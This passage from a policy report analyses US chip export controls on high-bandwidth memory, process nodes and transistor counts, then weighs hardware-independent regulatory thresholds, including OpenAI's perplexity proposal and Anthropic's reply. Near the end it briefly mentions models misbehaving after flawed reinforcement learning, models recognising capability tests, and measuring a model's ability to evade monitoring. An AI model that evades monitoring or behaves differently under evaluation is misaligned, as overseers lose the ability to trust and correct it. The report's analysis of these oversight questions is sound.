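| Graphics or mobile DRAM | No | Depends on its score | Yes | Speed |

### China's supply of HBM

Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the control took effect. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* cites reports that Huawei and others bought 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the preceding month, probably for more than $1 billion. The price of roughly $140 each suggests that these were whole stacks rather than single dies. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so the purchase would supply about 875,000 of these processors. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

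Whether memory limited Huawei's output in 2025 depends on whose estimate of that output is right. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At eight stacks each, those chips would use 1.6 million stacks a year, so the stockpile would last eight years and the shortage would be of processors. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei was making far more chips, partly from dies it had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and concluded in September 2025 that HBM had become the bottleneck.

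Domestic production was small. The same analysis projected that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. The December 2024 rule makes expansion harder because it also restricts equipment for etching the vertical holes that connect the layers of a stack.

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use HBM of its own design. It planned to give the first chip with this memory, the Ascend 950PR, 128 gigabytes of capacity and 1,600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. A card based on the chip, launched in March 2026, had 112 gigabytes and 1,400 gigabytes per second. The card's bandwidth is less than half that of the 910C, which used imported stacks, and would allow about 20 tokens per second in the example. Huawei intended the chip mainly for reading prompts, which needs more arithmetic than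 bandwidth, so the slower memory is not clear proof of a shortage. It also planned a sister chip with 4,000 gigabytes per second for the end of 2026.

Other Chinese engineers want to do without separate stacks. In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, proposed bonding 18-nanometre DRAM onto 14-nanometre logic. Wei said the resulting chip could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre GPUs, performing 120 trillion operations per second at 60 watts. If that speed and the H100's are both for 16-bit numbers, the chip would perform more operations per watt than an H100, but it would take eight of them to match one H100's speed. Wei described a design and gave no test results from a working chip.

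### The control point and its side effects

The case for memory as the best place to apply controls rests on cost and concentration. HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers, and nearly all of it comes from three companies within reach of American law. A Chinese designer who obtains enough logic dies still cannot finish a competitive chip without HBM. The alternatives now available are also worse for the work that worries BIS most: SRAM takes too much silicon, graphics memory is too slow, and bonded DRAM is unproven at scale.

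Critics reply that the control speeds up the development of designs that would make it useless. When Huawei could buy Samsung's HBM, it had little reason to buy an inferior product from a domestic supplier. Now CXMT has a guaranteed customer in Huawei, which will tolerate low yields and help improve them. Wei's proposal is also attractive under the control because it needs neither imported stacks nor the newest logic process.

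This argument is plausible for domestic HBM but weaker for designs that use no HBM. Cerebras and Groq chose SRAM for its speed before the control existed, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology even though it can buy HBM from all three suppliers. High memory prices, like the control, encourage designers to avoid HBM. AI Frontiers estimates that DRAM costs rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because memory makers had shifted production to HBM. American companies therefore have their own reasons to develop alternatives, and Chinese engineers can learn from what those companies publish.

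The two sides differ most on timing. If CXMT keeps making about 2 million stacks a year, its output supports about as much computing as 200,000 H100s, and the control keeps China's computing supply well below what its companies want to buy. If production grows fivefold, the supply of logic chips becomes the limit instead. In the meantime, licences for 200,000 H200s would give Chinese developers as much processing power as a year of CXMT's current output supports, with faster memory.

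## Manufacturing controls: process nodes and transistor counts

TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth describe a finished chip. BIS also applies controls at the factory, where the manufacturer may not know how well a customer's chip performs but always knows which process it is using. These controls rely on the process node and the number of transistors. Neither measures computing performance, so the controls work only if powerful AI chips differ from other chips in process node or transistor count.

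### What a node name means

A process node's name is a length in nanometres. Until the 1990s it roughly matched a real dimension, such as the length of a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off. Each new name was about 0.7 times the last, because shrinking both sides of a transistor by that factor halves its area. Manufacturers kept this sequence of names after they began to improve transistors in other ways. On TSMC's 5-nanometre process, neighbouring gates are about 51 nanometres apart.

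The step from 20 to 16 nanometres shows how loosely process names had come to match physical dimensions. TSMC kept the spacing of its finest wires at 64 nanometres and changed the shape of the transistor instead. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel just below the surface of the silicon, and the gate controls it from above. If the channel is very short, some current leaks through even when the transistor is off. Engineers therefore turned the channel into a thin upright fin and wrapped the gate around three sides. The newest processes use stacked sheets of silicon with the gate all the way around each one. Both designs are non-planar and let a chip run billions of transistors without wasting too much power.

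### The definition of an advanced node

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "advanced-node integrated circuits" by separate criteria for logic and for two kinds of memory. A circuit that meets any one criterion qualifies.

| Type of chip | Criteria since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nanometres or less |
| NAND flash, used for storage | 128 layers or more |
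| DRAM | Memory cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres; more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre; or more than 3,000 vertical connections through each die |

The definition applies mainly to factories. Suppliers need a licence to send many goods to a factory in China that makes such chips, and Americans face restrictions on helping it.

The regulation defines "16/14 nanometres" by reference to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap. Renaming a 14-nanometre process would not exempt a manufacturer, because almost all such processes use non-planar transistors, which the definition covers separately. But the non-planar criterion also covers some old chips. Intel introduced non-planar transistors, built with fins, at 22 nanometres, so the definition includes its desktop processors from 2012, which had about 1.4 billion transistors.

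The DRAM criteria show what can go wrong when a rule relies on node names. In October 2022 BIS set the limit at an "18 nm half pitch", which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array. A DRAM cell typically has the area of six squares whose sides are one half pitch long, so the roadmap's figure for an 18-nanometre cell is 6 × 0.018², or 0.00194 square micrometres. BIS put this figure, rounded to 0.0019, in the December 2024 rule. It then found that cells in real 18-nanometre products were larger than the roadmap's theoretical model implied, so the definition missed factories BIS had meant to cover. Six weeks after the December rule, BIS raised the limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, which by the same formula corresponds to a half pitch of about 21 nanometres.

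Exporters calculate the density of a DRAM stack by dividing its total capacity by its footprint. Four old dies with 0.06 gigabits per square millimetre each would therefore make a stack with 0.24, above the limit. For stacked logic, however, BIS has exporters count the area of every level when they calculate performance density.

### The foundry presumption

In an August 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), described the case behind the bureau's January 2025 foundry rule. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered about $500 million of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products, then passed the dies to Huawei, which was under strict US export restrictions. The research firm TechInsights found TSMC's dies inside Huawei's AI processors in October 2024.

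BIS had already told factories to treat a design with over 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090. The new rule therefore starts from the process node. If a logic chip uses non-planar transistors or a node of 16/14 nanometres or less, the factory and any outside packaging company must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centres. They then need a licence unless they can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

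- An approved or authorised designer supplies a data sheet or statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits in 3A090.a.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation.

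BIS initially approved 33 designers and 24 packaging companies. The designers include Nvidia, Intel, IBM and Cerebras, but not Groq or Lightmatter. "Authorised" designers are headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, have no Chinese parent, and agree to supply information that the factory reports to BIS every quarter.

That status is about to become temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cutoff from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, only designers that have applied for approval can be authorised, and their status ends 180 days after they apply. A designer that applies on the last day would keep it until 29 June 2027. On a literal reading, one that applied in June 2026 and was still waiting for approval at the cutoff would lose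 the status immediately.

The transistor limit depends on the year and on whether the package contains HBM.

| Year of export | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, because the rule gives no higher figure |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The missing figure for 2028 is probably a drafting error. A nearby paragraph contains a more serious error, requiring factories to presume that a chip belongs in 3A090.a if its transistor count is "below 30 billion". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended the reverse, and the rule's introduction correctly refers to chips that exceed the limit. BIS repeated the mistake when it reprinted the entry a month later.

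### An example near the limit

A factory can estimate the number of transistors with this formula:

approximated transistor count = transistors per square millimetre that the process can hold × die area

The estimate adds up the results for all advanced logic dies in the package. Suppose a start-up orders a 250-square-millimetre chip without HBM, on a process that can hold 130 million transistors per square millimetre. The estimate is 32.5 billion transistors, which is over the 2026 limit.

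Real chips are less dense than the process allows, so BIS also lets the factory count the transistors with software that reads the design file. If the count is 24 billion, the factory can attest to it and ship the chip. In 2027 the limit without HBM rises to 35 billion, so the factory could rely on the quick estimate, but in 2028 it would apparently need the design file again. If the start-up put two of these dies in one package, the total would be 48 billion, which is over the limit in any year.

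The two methods can give very different transistor counts. Processes of the 12-nanometre generation hold up to about 37 million transistors per square millimetre. For IBM's 800-square-millimetre NorthPole chip, the quick method would give 29.6 billion transistors, about a third more than the actual 22 billion.

### What a transistor count predicts

The Sophgo dies would probably have exceeded the transistor-count threshold. TSMC's 7-nanometre process holds about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so even a 400-square-millimetre die has an estimated 36 billion.

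But BIS goes further and considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. Groq's first language processing unit is a counterexample. It was made on a 14-nanometre process and has 26.8 billion transistors, comfortably below the limit. Yet its rated speed of 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 6,000, well above the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.a.

Newer designs widen this gap. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 198 per billion. At that rate, a chip with 30 billion transistors would score about 5,900. Rubin has 336 billion transistors and a TPP of 140,000. At Rubin's rate, the same 30-billion-transistor chip would score 12,500, about four-fifths of an H100's score. The higher limits for chips without HBM will add to the problem from 2027.

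An attestation only overcomes the presumption, so a chip like Groq's still needs a licence to go to China. But a factory that has the attestation has less reason to look further, and a dishonest customer would not volunteer the chip's score. BIS could reduce this risk by lowering the transistor limit as designers get more performance from each transistor, though a lower limit would catch more ordinary chips.

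### Designers under the November 2026 rule

After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether factories still had to follow the foundry rule, which relied on a worldwide licence requirement first introduced in the Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other factories had continued to comply, but warned that they might decide they no longer had to. BIS answered the main question in November 2026 by amending the presumption, which confirmed that it still applies.

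The amendment concerns who designed the chip, not the technical content of the design. According to the South Korean technology newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), attestations of transistor counts no longer overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil, or one of the country groups that BIS considers a concern, which include China and Russia.

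According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia and splitting AI processors into designs with transistor counts below the limit. The count covers only the transistors in one package, so it cannot reveal such a plan. A customer could order a hundred thousand packages with 29 billion transistors each, and every one would pass.

The factory now needs a licence unless the designer in one of these places has approved or authorised status. A company headquartered in Singapore cannot be authorised, because Singapore is not in the qualifying country groups, but it can apply for approval. A designer with a Chinese parent company cannot obtain either status, so the factory making its chips would need a licence even for a television or car chip with 2 billion transistors made on a 16-nanometre process.

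This makes the presumption less dependent on transistor counts but much broader. A neuromorphic start-up in Singapore that orders a small 12-nanometre chip must go through the same approval process as a company that designs data-centre processors. The start-up could avoid the presumption by choosing a planar 28-nanometre process, whatever its chip can do.

### Unconventional chips on old and new nodes

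Node-based controls assume that advanced AI needs dense digital logic made on recent processes, which is largely true for digital chips. IBM's TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip from 2014 made on a planar 28-nanometre process, has 5.4 billion transistors on 430 square millimetres. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,400 square millimetres, more than seven times the largest die that standard lithography machines can print, and would use far more power than the H100 does.

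Analog arrays and optical meshes do not get their speed from large numbers of small transistors, so the assumption is weaker for them. The table compares published chips, with scores for the unconventional ones based on the speeds and number formats their makers report.

| Chip | Process | Area (mm²) | Transistors | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm class | 814 | 80 billion | 15,800 |
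| Groq, first generation | 14 nm | 725 | 26.8 billion | 6,000 |
| IBM NorthPole | 12 nm | 800 | 22 billion | 1,600 |
| Lightmatter photonic processor | Photonic and digital dies | Several dies | 50 billion | 1,050 |
| IBM 64-core analog chip | 14 nm | 144 | Not published | 505 |
| Mythic M1076, analog | 40 nm, planar | About 295, including package | Not published | 200 |
| Intel Loihi 2, spiking | Intel 4 | 31 | 2.3 billion | 5 to 140 |
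| IBM TrueNorth, spiking | 28 nm, planar | 430 | 5.4 billion | About 1 |

Transistor counts are a poor guide to the performance of these chips. Groq's chip has a TPP of about 220 per billion transistors, and Lightmatter's about 21. Lightmatter's processor would far exceed the transistor limit, although its TPP is below every threshold in 3A090. Fifty billion planar transistors would cover thousands of square millimetres, so its digital dies almost certainly use non-planar transistors, which count towards the limit. Unless Lightmatter had approved or authorised status, its factory might need a licence for a chip whose TPP would exempt it.

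The opposite error could occur with chips like the M1076, which stores its weights in flash memory cells. The M1076 is a 40-nanometre planar chip, so it falls outside the definition of advanced-node logic. Its flash cells are not 128-layer NAND, and its transistors count as zero in the foundry test. The presumption therefore does not apply when a factory makes the chip, whoever designed it and however many multiply-accumulates it performs.

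Existing chips of this kind are too weak for the gap to matter. Reaching a TPP of 4,800 would take 24 M1076s. Each holds about 80 million weights, so a model with 70 billion weights would need 875 of them just to store its weights. IBM's analog chip has a TPP of 3.5 per square millimetre, compared with 19.4 for the H100, and IBM made it on a 14-nanometre process that the controls cover. Spiking chips made on mature nodes are further behind, at least in TPP.

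A better analog chip could change this. The 40-nanometre chip with 29 analog arrays described earlier just exceeds a TPP of 4,800. If BIS decided that 3A090 covers analog units, the exporter would need a licence to send that chip to China, but the factory rule would not help reveal a designer who lied about the chip's performance.

### The digital parts around an analog or optical chip

Defenders of node-based controls can reply that such chips still need advanced digital logic and memory around them, which the controls cover. This reply is persuasive for photonic chips. The 256-by-256 optical mesh described earlier takes in 256 numbers 10 billion times a second. At 8 bits per number, that is 2,560 gigabytes per second in and the same amount out, each about three-quarters of an H100's memory bandwidth. The mesh also holds only 65,536 weights at a time. The chip would need fast memory to reload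 it more than a million times when passing tokens through a model with 70 billion weights.

Analog arrays avoid much of this traffic because the weights stay in place. But a language model also has to compare each token with earlier ones, using values that change throughout a conversation. Flash cells wear out with rewriting, so they are unsuitable for storing these values. The designer needs digital circuits for the comparison and DRAM or SRAM for the key-value cache.

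Some of the supporting circuits, however, do not need a new process. The converters between analog and digital signals shrink less than digital logic does on newer processes, and they often benefit from the higher voltages of older ones. A designer could therefore put the arrays and converters on a 40-nanometre die and everything else on a much smaller advanced die.

Such a hybrid would still depend on advanced logic but would use less of it. Suppose the arrays handled 90% of a model's multiplications and the need for advanced silicon fell in proportion. A country with enough advanced capacity for 100,000 processors could then build up to a million. That is a best case, since the need for memory and communication would not shrink as much. Still, a mature-node technology could weaken the controls without fully replacing advanced chips.

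### Equipment controls

Controls on manufacturing equipment avoid some of these classification problems because they describe what a machine does to a wafer. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls equipment that etches silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. Manufacturers use this selectivity to make gate-all-around transistors. The control applies whether the finished chip is a GPU, a spiking processor or the control die for an optical mesh.

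Another entry covers machines for etching the deep holes that connect stacked dies. It applies to machines that remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon per minute, keep depth variation across the wafer to 2% or less, and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Memory makers need such machines for HBM, but the control could also affect other designs that connect dies vertically, including some kinds of DRAM bonded to a processor.

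BIS also controls add-ons that improve older lithography machines. Since January 2025, these controls have covered parts, software and technology designed or modified to let certain deep-ultraviolet machines print smaller features or align successive layers more accurately. A factory therefore cannot legally avoid the control by buying a permitted machine and importing the upgrade separately.

Equipment controls therefore reach further than chip definitions and affect a country's own factories as well as its imports. But BIS set the technical limits in these controls with advanced digital chips and memory in mind. A photonic die made on a 90-nanometre process needs neither gate-all-around transistors nor the finest lithography. Factories can also make 40-nanometre analog chips without most of the listed equipment.

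The restrictions on supplying advanced factories have a similar limit. If a Chinese factory makes 14-nanometre logic, suppliers need a licence for a wide range of goods, even those meant for an older production line in the same facility. A factory that makes only 40-nanometre chips is outside this restriction. BIS could extend the controls to such factories, but they also make chips for cars, appliances and power supplies, so an extension would be hard to justify while mature-node AI chips remain so far behind.

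### Large chips that are not for AI

The foundry rule already affects many products with little connection to AI training. Apple's M3 Pro, a laptop processor, has 37 billion transistors, and its M4 has 28 billion. The M4's AI circuits perform 38 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 300. Apple is an approved designer, so a data sheet is enough for both chips. A smaller company might need a licence for a processor like the M3 Pro but only an attestation for one like the M4.

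On-chip memory can account for much of a chip's transistor count. Each bit of SRAM usually takes six transistors, so a 256-megabyte cache on a server processor uses over 12 billion. That is more than a third of the allowance, although the cache does no arithmetic.

In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) proposed exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for AI training. At the H100's ratio of total processing performance (TPP) to transistors, a chip just under that limit would still have a TPP of nearly 2,000 and a high enough performance density to fall under 3A090.a. At Rubin's ratio, its TPP would be about 4,200. A blanket exemption would therefore make it easier to avoid the controls by splitting a large processor into small chips. The association's fallback proposal is safer because it would deny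 the exemption to chips with HBM or fast connections to other dies.

The association also asked BIS to leave out dummy transistors, which compute nothing and are added to keep the surface even during production. BIS's instructions refer to "both active and passive" transistors, so a factory that counts from the design file may have to include them. If our 24-billion-transistor example also had 7 billion dummies, it would exceed the limit only because of them.

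Another complaint is that a factory must have the approved packaging company's attestation before shipping the dies to it, but the packaging company cannot examine the finished package until it has assembled them. Before then, it can only attest to the planned design. BIS could accept a provisional statement and require confirmation after packaging, which would also give it a chance to detect changes.

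An exemption is easier to justify for prototypes. Designers often share a wafer to reduce costs, and each receives a few hundred dies. The association suggested exempting up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer in each shared production run. Even if all 600 dies had 30 billion transistors and matched the H100's TPP per transistor, their combined TPP would equal that of only about 225 H100s. BIS would have to stop customers from placing repeated orders, but the exemption would help small companies and universities test new kinds of hardware.

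## Measures that depend less on the type of hardware

A government could measure the electricity a data centre draws, the money a developer spends or earns, the time a machine takes to complete a set task, or the abilities of the finished model, instead of examining chips or factories. In principle, these measures all apply to analog and optical computers as well as GPUs. But their thresholds may still depend on GPUs, and some of the measures are harder to check than a data sheet.

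### Electric power

The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. The order speeds up permits and offers financial support, so developers want to exceed the threshold. If a government used the same figure to restrict data centres, developers would want to stay below it.

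Outsiders can measure a data centre's power use fairly easily. Utilities already meter large sites, and Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But power readings alone can't show whether a site is training AI or running climate simulations or financial models. Software that combines power readings with data on network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on developers who disguise their work.

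The threshold of 100 megawatts roughly matches the American training threshold of 10^26 operations, provided the machines are H100s. If 22,000 H100s need 31 megawatts, 100 megawatts will run about 71,000. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 41 days. Machines that did ten times as much work per joule could do the same with 10 megawatts, far below the power threshold. Improvements in GPUs also reduce the power needed, but more slowly. At its rated power, an H100 performs about 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the A100, which came out two years earlier.

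Power still works well as a measure when training is split across several sites. If a developer spread a 10-gigawatt run over two dozen data centres, as Epoch AI considered feasible, each would draw over 400 megawatts.

### Cost and revenue

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. If the rental price fell to $1 an hour, the same training would cost $70 million, below the threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments.

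An accountant can check a developer's spending on computing from its cloud bills, but many developers own their chips. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with this by valuing computing at average cloud prices. That works for GPUs, which many companies rent out, but an hour on a photonic prototype has no market price.

Defenders of power and cost thresholds can argue that leading developers spend the savings from better hardware on larger training runs. So far these developers have done so, and their data centres keep growing. But the argument doesn't apply to a developer who only wants to reproduce last year's best model for a tenth of the price.

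A revenue threshold avoids the problem of valuing hardware, and auditors already check revenue. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York's amendments adopted the same figure. But both laws apply this test only to companies that have already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so it can't cover a model that the operation count has missed. It can also exempt a well-funded company with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product.

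Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that regulation could instead depend on a company's total spending on AI research and development. This would cover a developer that trains many models just below a threshold, or one with no revenue. The company would have to separate AI research from its other spending, which is easier for Anthropic than for Google.

### Speed on a set task

A regulator could also time a machine on a real job. MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, measures how long a system takes to train a specified model to a specified quality. Such a test needs no rule about sparsity or bit length, because skipped zeros and shorter numbers reduce the time. An analog machine fails the test if noise keeps it from reaching the required quality.

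Measuring a chip on two tasks would reveal more than measuring it on one. By the earlier estimates, Nvidia's H20 trains models at about 15% of the H100's speed but generates text for a single user at 119%. Officials who had both figures in 2023 would have seen this difference, which the H20's TPP did not show.

The January 2026 rule already sends chips to independent laboratories, which could run such tests. But the results would depend heavily on the software and settings. In IBM's comparison, an H100 produced about eight times as many tokens per second for 16 users as for one. Manufacturers normally tune their software to get the best score, but an exporter who wanted to avoid a licence would have a reason not to. Even an accurate score could become outdated if programmers doubled the chip's speed after it shipped.

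A set task also assumes a particular kind of model. If the task is to train a transformer, a probabilistic chip gets no score, even if its owner can use it to train an equally capable model of another kind. The model may also be too large for one chip. Holding a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes 140 Groq 3 LPUs, so a laboratory would have to test a whole system and then decide how much of its speed to attribute to each chip.

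### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well the model itself predicts text (Pachocki, 2026).

To calculate it, a tester gives the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens, the log-perplexity, also called loss, is:

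loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 4, the same as if the model had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower loss or perplexity means better predictions.

The calculation of a model's loss does not depend on the type of hardware used for training. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not capture. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on test data from the company's own code. It measured the loss after pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and before reinforcement learning.

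Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

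Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed up eight days later by calling for limits that would require safeguards before each step up.

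A common limit would need a unit that is comparable across models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of its negative log probabilities) of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.69, which is within Pachocki's range. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and a third party could supply the same test text to every company.

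### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December 2026. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives figures from the reply that compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

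| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Caputo (2025) had already made a similar criticism, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, of existing laws, which are largely based on the assumption that greater capability comes from larger pretraining runs.

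Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes his argument that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so the first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but detecting subtler ones would require access to the company's training data and methods.

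Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents in which its models misbehaved.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies so directly, since companies under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

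Even without gaming, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose one model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each of two wrong answers 0.3. It is always right if it picks the most likely answer, but its perplexity is 2.5. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time, yet its perplexity is 1.4.

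The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, and never proposed using it alone. Larsen and colleagues list further problems but still favour a limit, because it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the standard later. But judging by o1 and o3, Kaplan is right that a limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes a model capable.

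Kaplan would track three other things: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors based at the companies would check the results. These measures don't depend on the type of chip either, but capability tests become less reliable as models get better at recognising them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of computing a company devotes to different activities. This measure does depend on hardware, because Anthropic uses three kinds of chip and needs a common unit to add up their computing.

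None of these model-based measures can replace TPP in export controls, because officials have to classify a chip before anyone trains a model on it. The measures are better suited to laws about models. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission consider benchmark results when it designates a model. It also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

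### Equivalence clauses and named products

Governments could also keep the present measures and add an equivalence clause for machines that do not use digital arithmetic. For an analog chip, the clause could base bit length on accuracy. A laboratory would multiply known matrices on the chip and find the shortest digital format whose errors are no larger than the chip's. If the example array of 1,024 by 1,024 cells matched 5-bit arithmetic, its TPP would be 2 × 10.5 × 5, or 105. Using the 8 bits of its converters instead would give 168.

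The clause would have to specify the operating mode, because repeating a reading improves accuracy. With four readings of each result, the array might match 6-bit arithmetic at a quarter of the speed, which gives a TPP of about 32. BIS already uses the highest score, so the array's TPP would be 105. A manufacturer could still add noise to the chips it submitted for testing and remove the noise later with new software.

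A broader clause might cover any device "equivalent in capability" to a listed chip. This would close more gaps, but exporters classify their own products and face up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, so they would reasonably want to know how to calculate equivalence.

Naming products is more precise. The April 2025 licence requirement named the H20 but also covered chips with matching bandwidth, so a new model number alone would not have avoided it. But officials can only name a product they know about, usually after the manufacturer has started selling it. This limitation matters less for photonic and analog processors than for GPUs, because so few companies make them that BIS could review each one.

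### Powers to revise the thresholds

Legislators can also let an agency update a threshold as technology changes. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks in response to developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to define its own technical conditions for models and clusters and update them regularly.

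| Threshold | Who can change it | Changed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No |
| Executive Order 14110, models and clusters | The Commerce Department, until the revocation | No; BIS proposed changes but never finalised them |
| California SB 53, 10^26 operations | The legislature; a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027 | No |
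| US chip controls | BIS | Yes, several times |

BIS can put an export rule into effect before it asks for comments, which helps explain why it has used its power most. The Commission may also be unsure which way to move its threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 operations, which would keep pace with larger training runs. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, so the change could exempt some of the most capable models in the world. A lower threshold would cover more efficient models but also many ordinary ones.

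The Commission's power is also limited to the thresholds and indicators in Article 51, so it does not cover the definition of a floating-point operation in Article 3. If a developer argued that its integer arithmetic did not count, the Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities, but only the EU's legislators could amend the definition.

### The case for leaving the parameters alone

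The existing parameters are easy to use. An exporter can work out a GPU's TPP in a minute from two figures on its data sheet, and an official can repeat the calculation. Power readings, training costs and benchmark times require more information and are easier to dispute. A definite rule also lets companies plan, which matters because a new chip takes years to design.

The rules also miss few machines that could train a frontier model today. Every frontier model whose hardware is publicly known was trained on GPUs or similar digital chips. The only unconventional machines that have trained a large language model, Cerebras's wafers, are also digital, and TPP covers them easily. No analog, photonic or neuromorphic machine has come close to training one. Rewriting the rules for these machines now would mean guessing which designs will succeed and what units will suit them.

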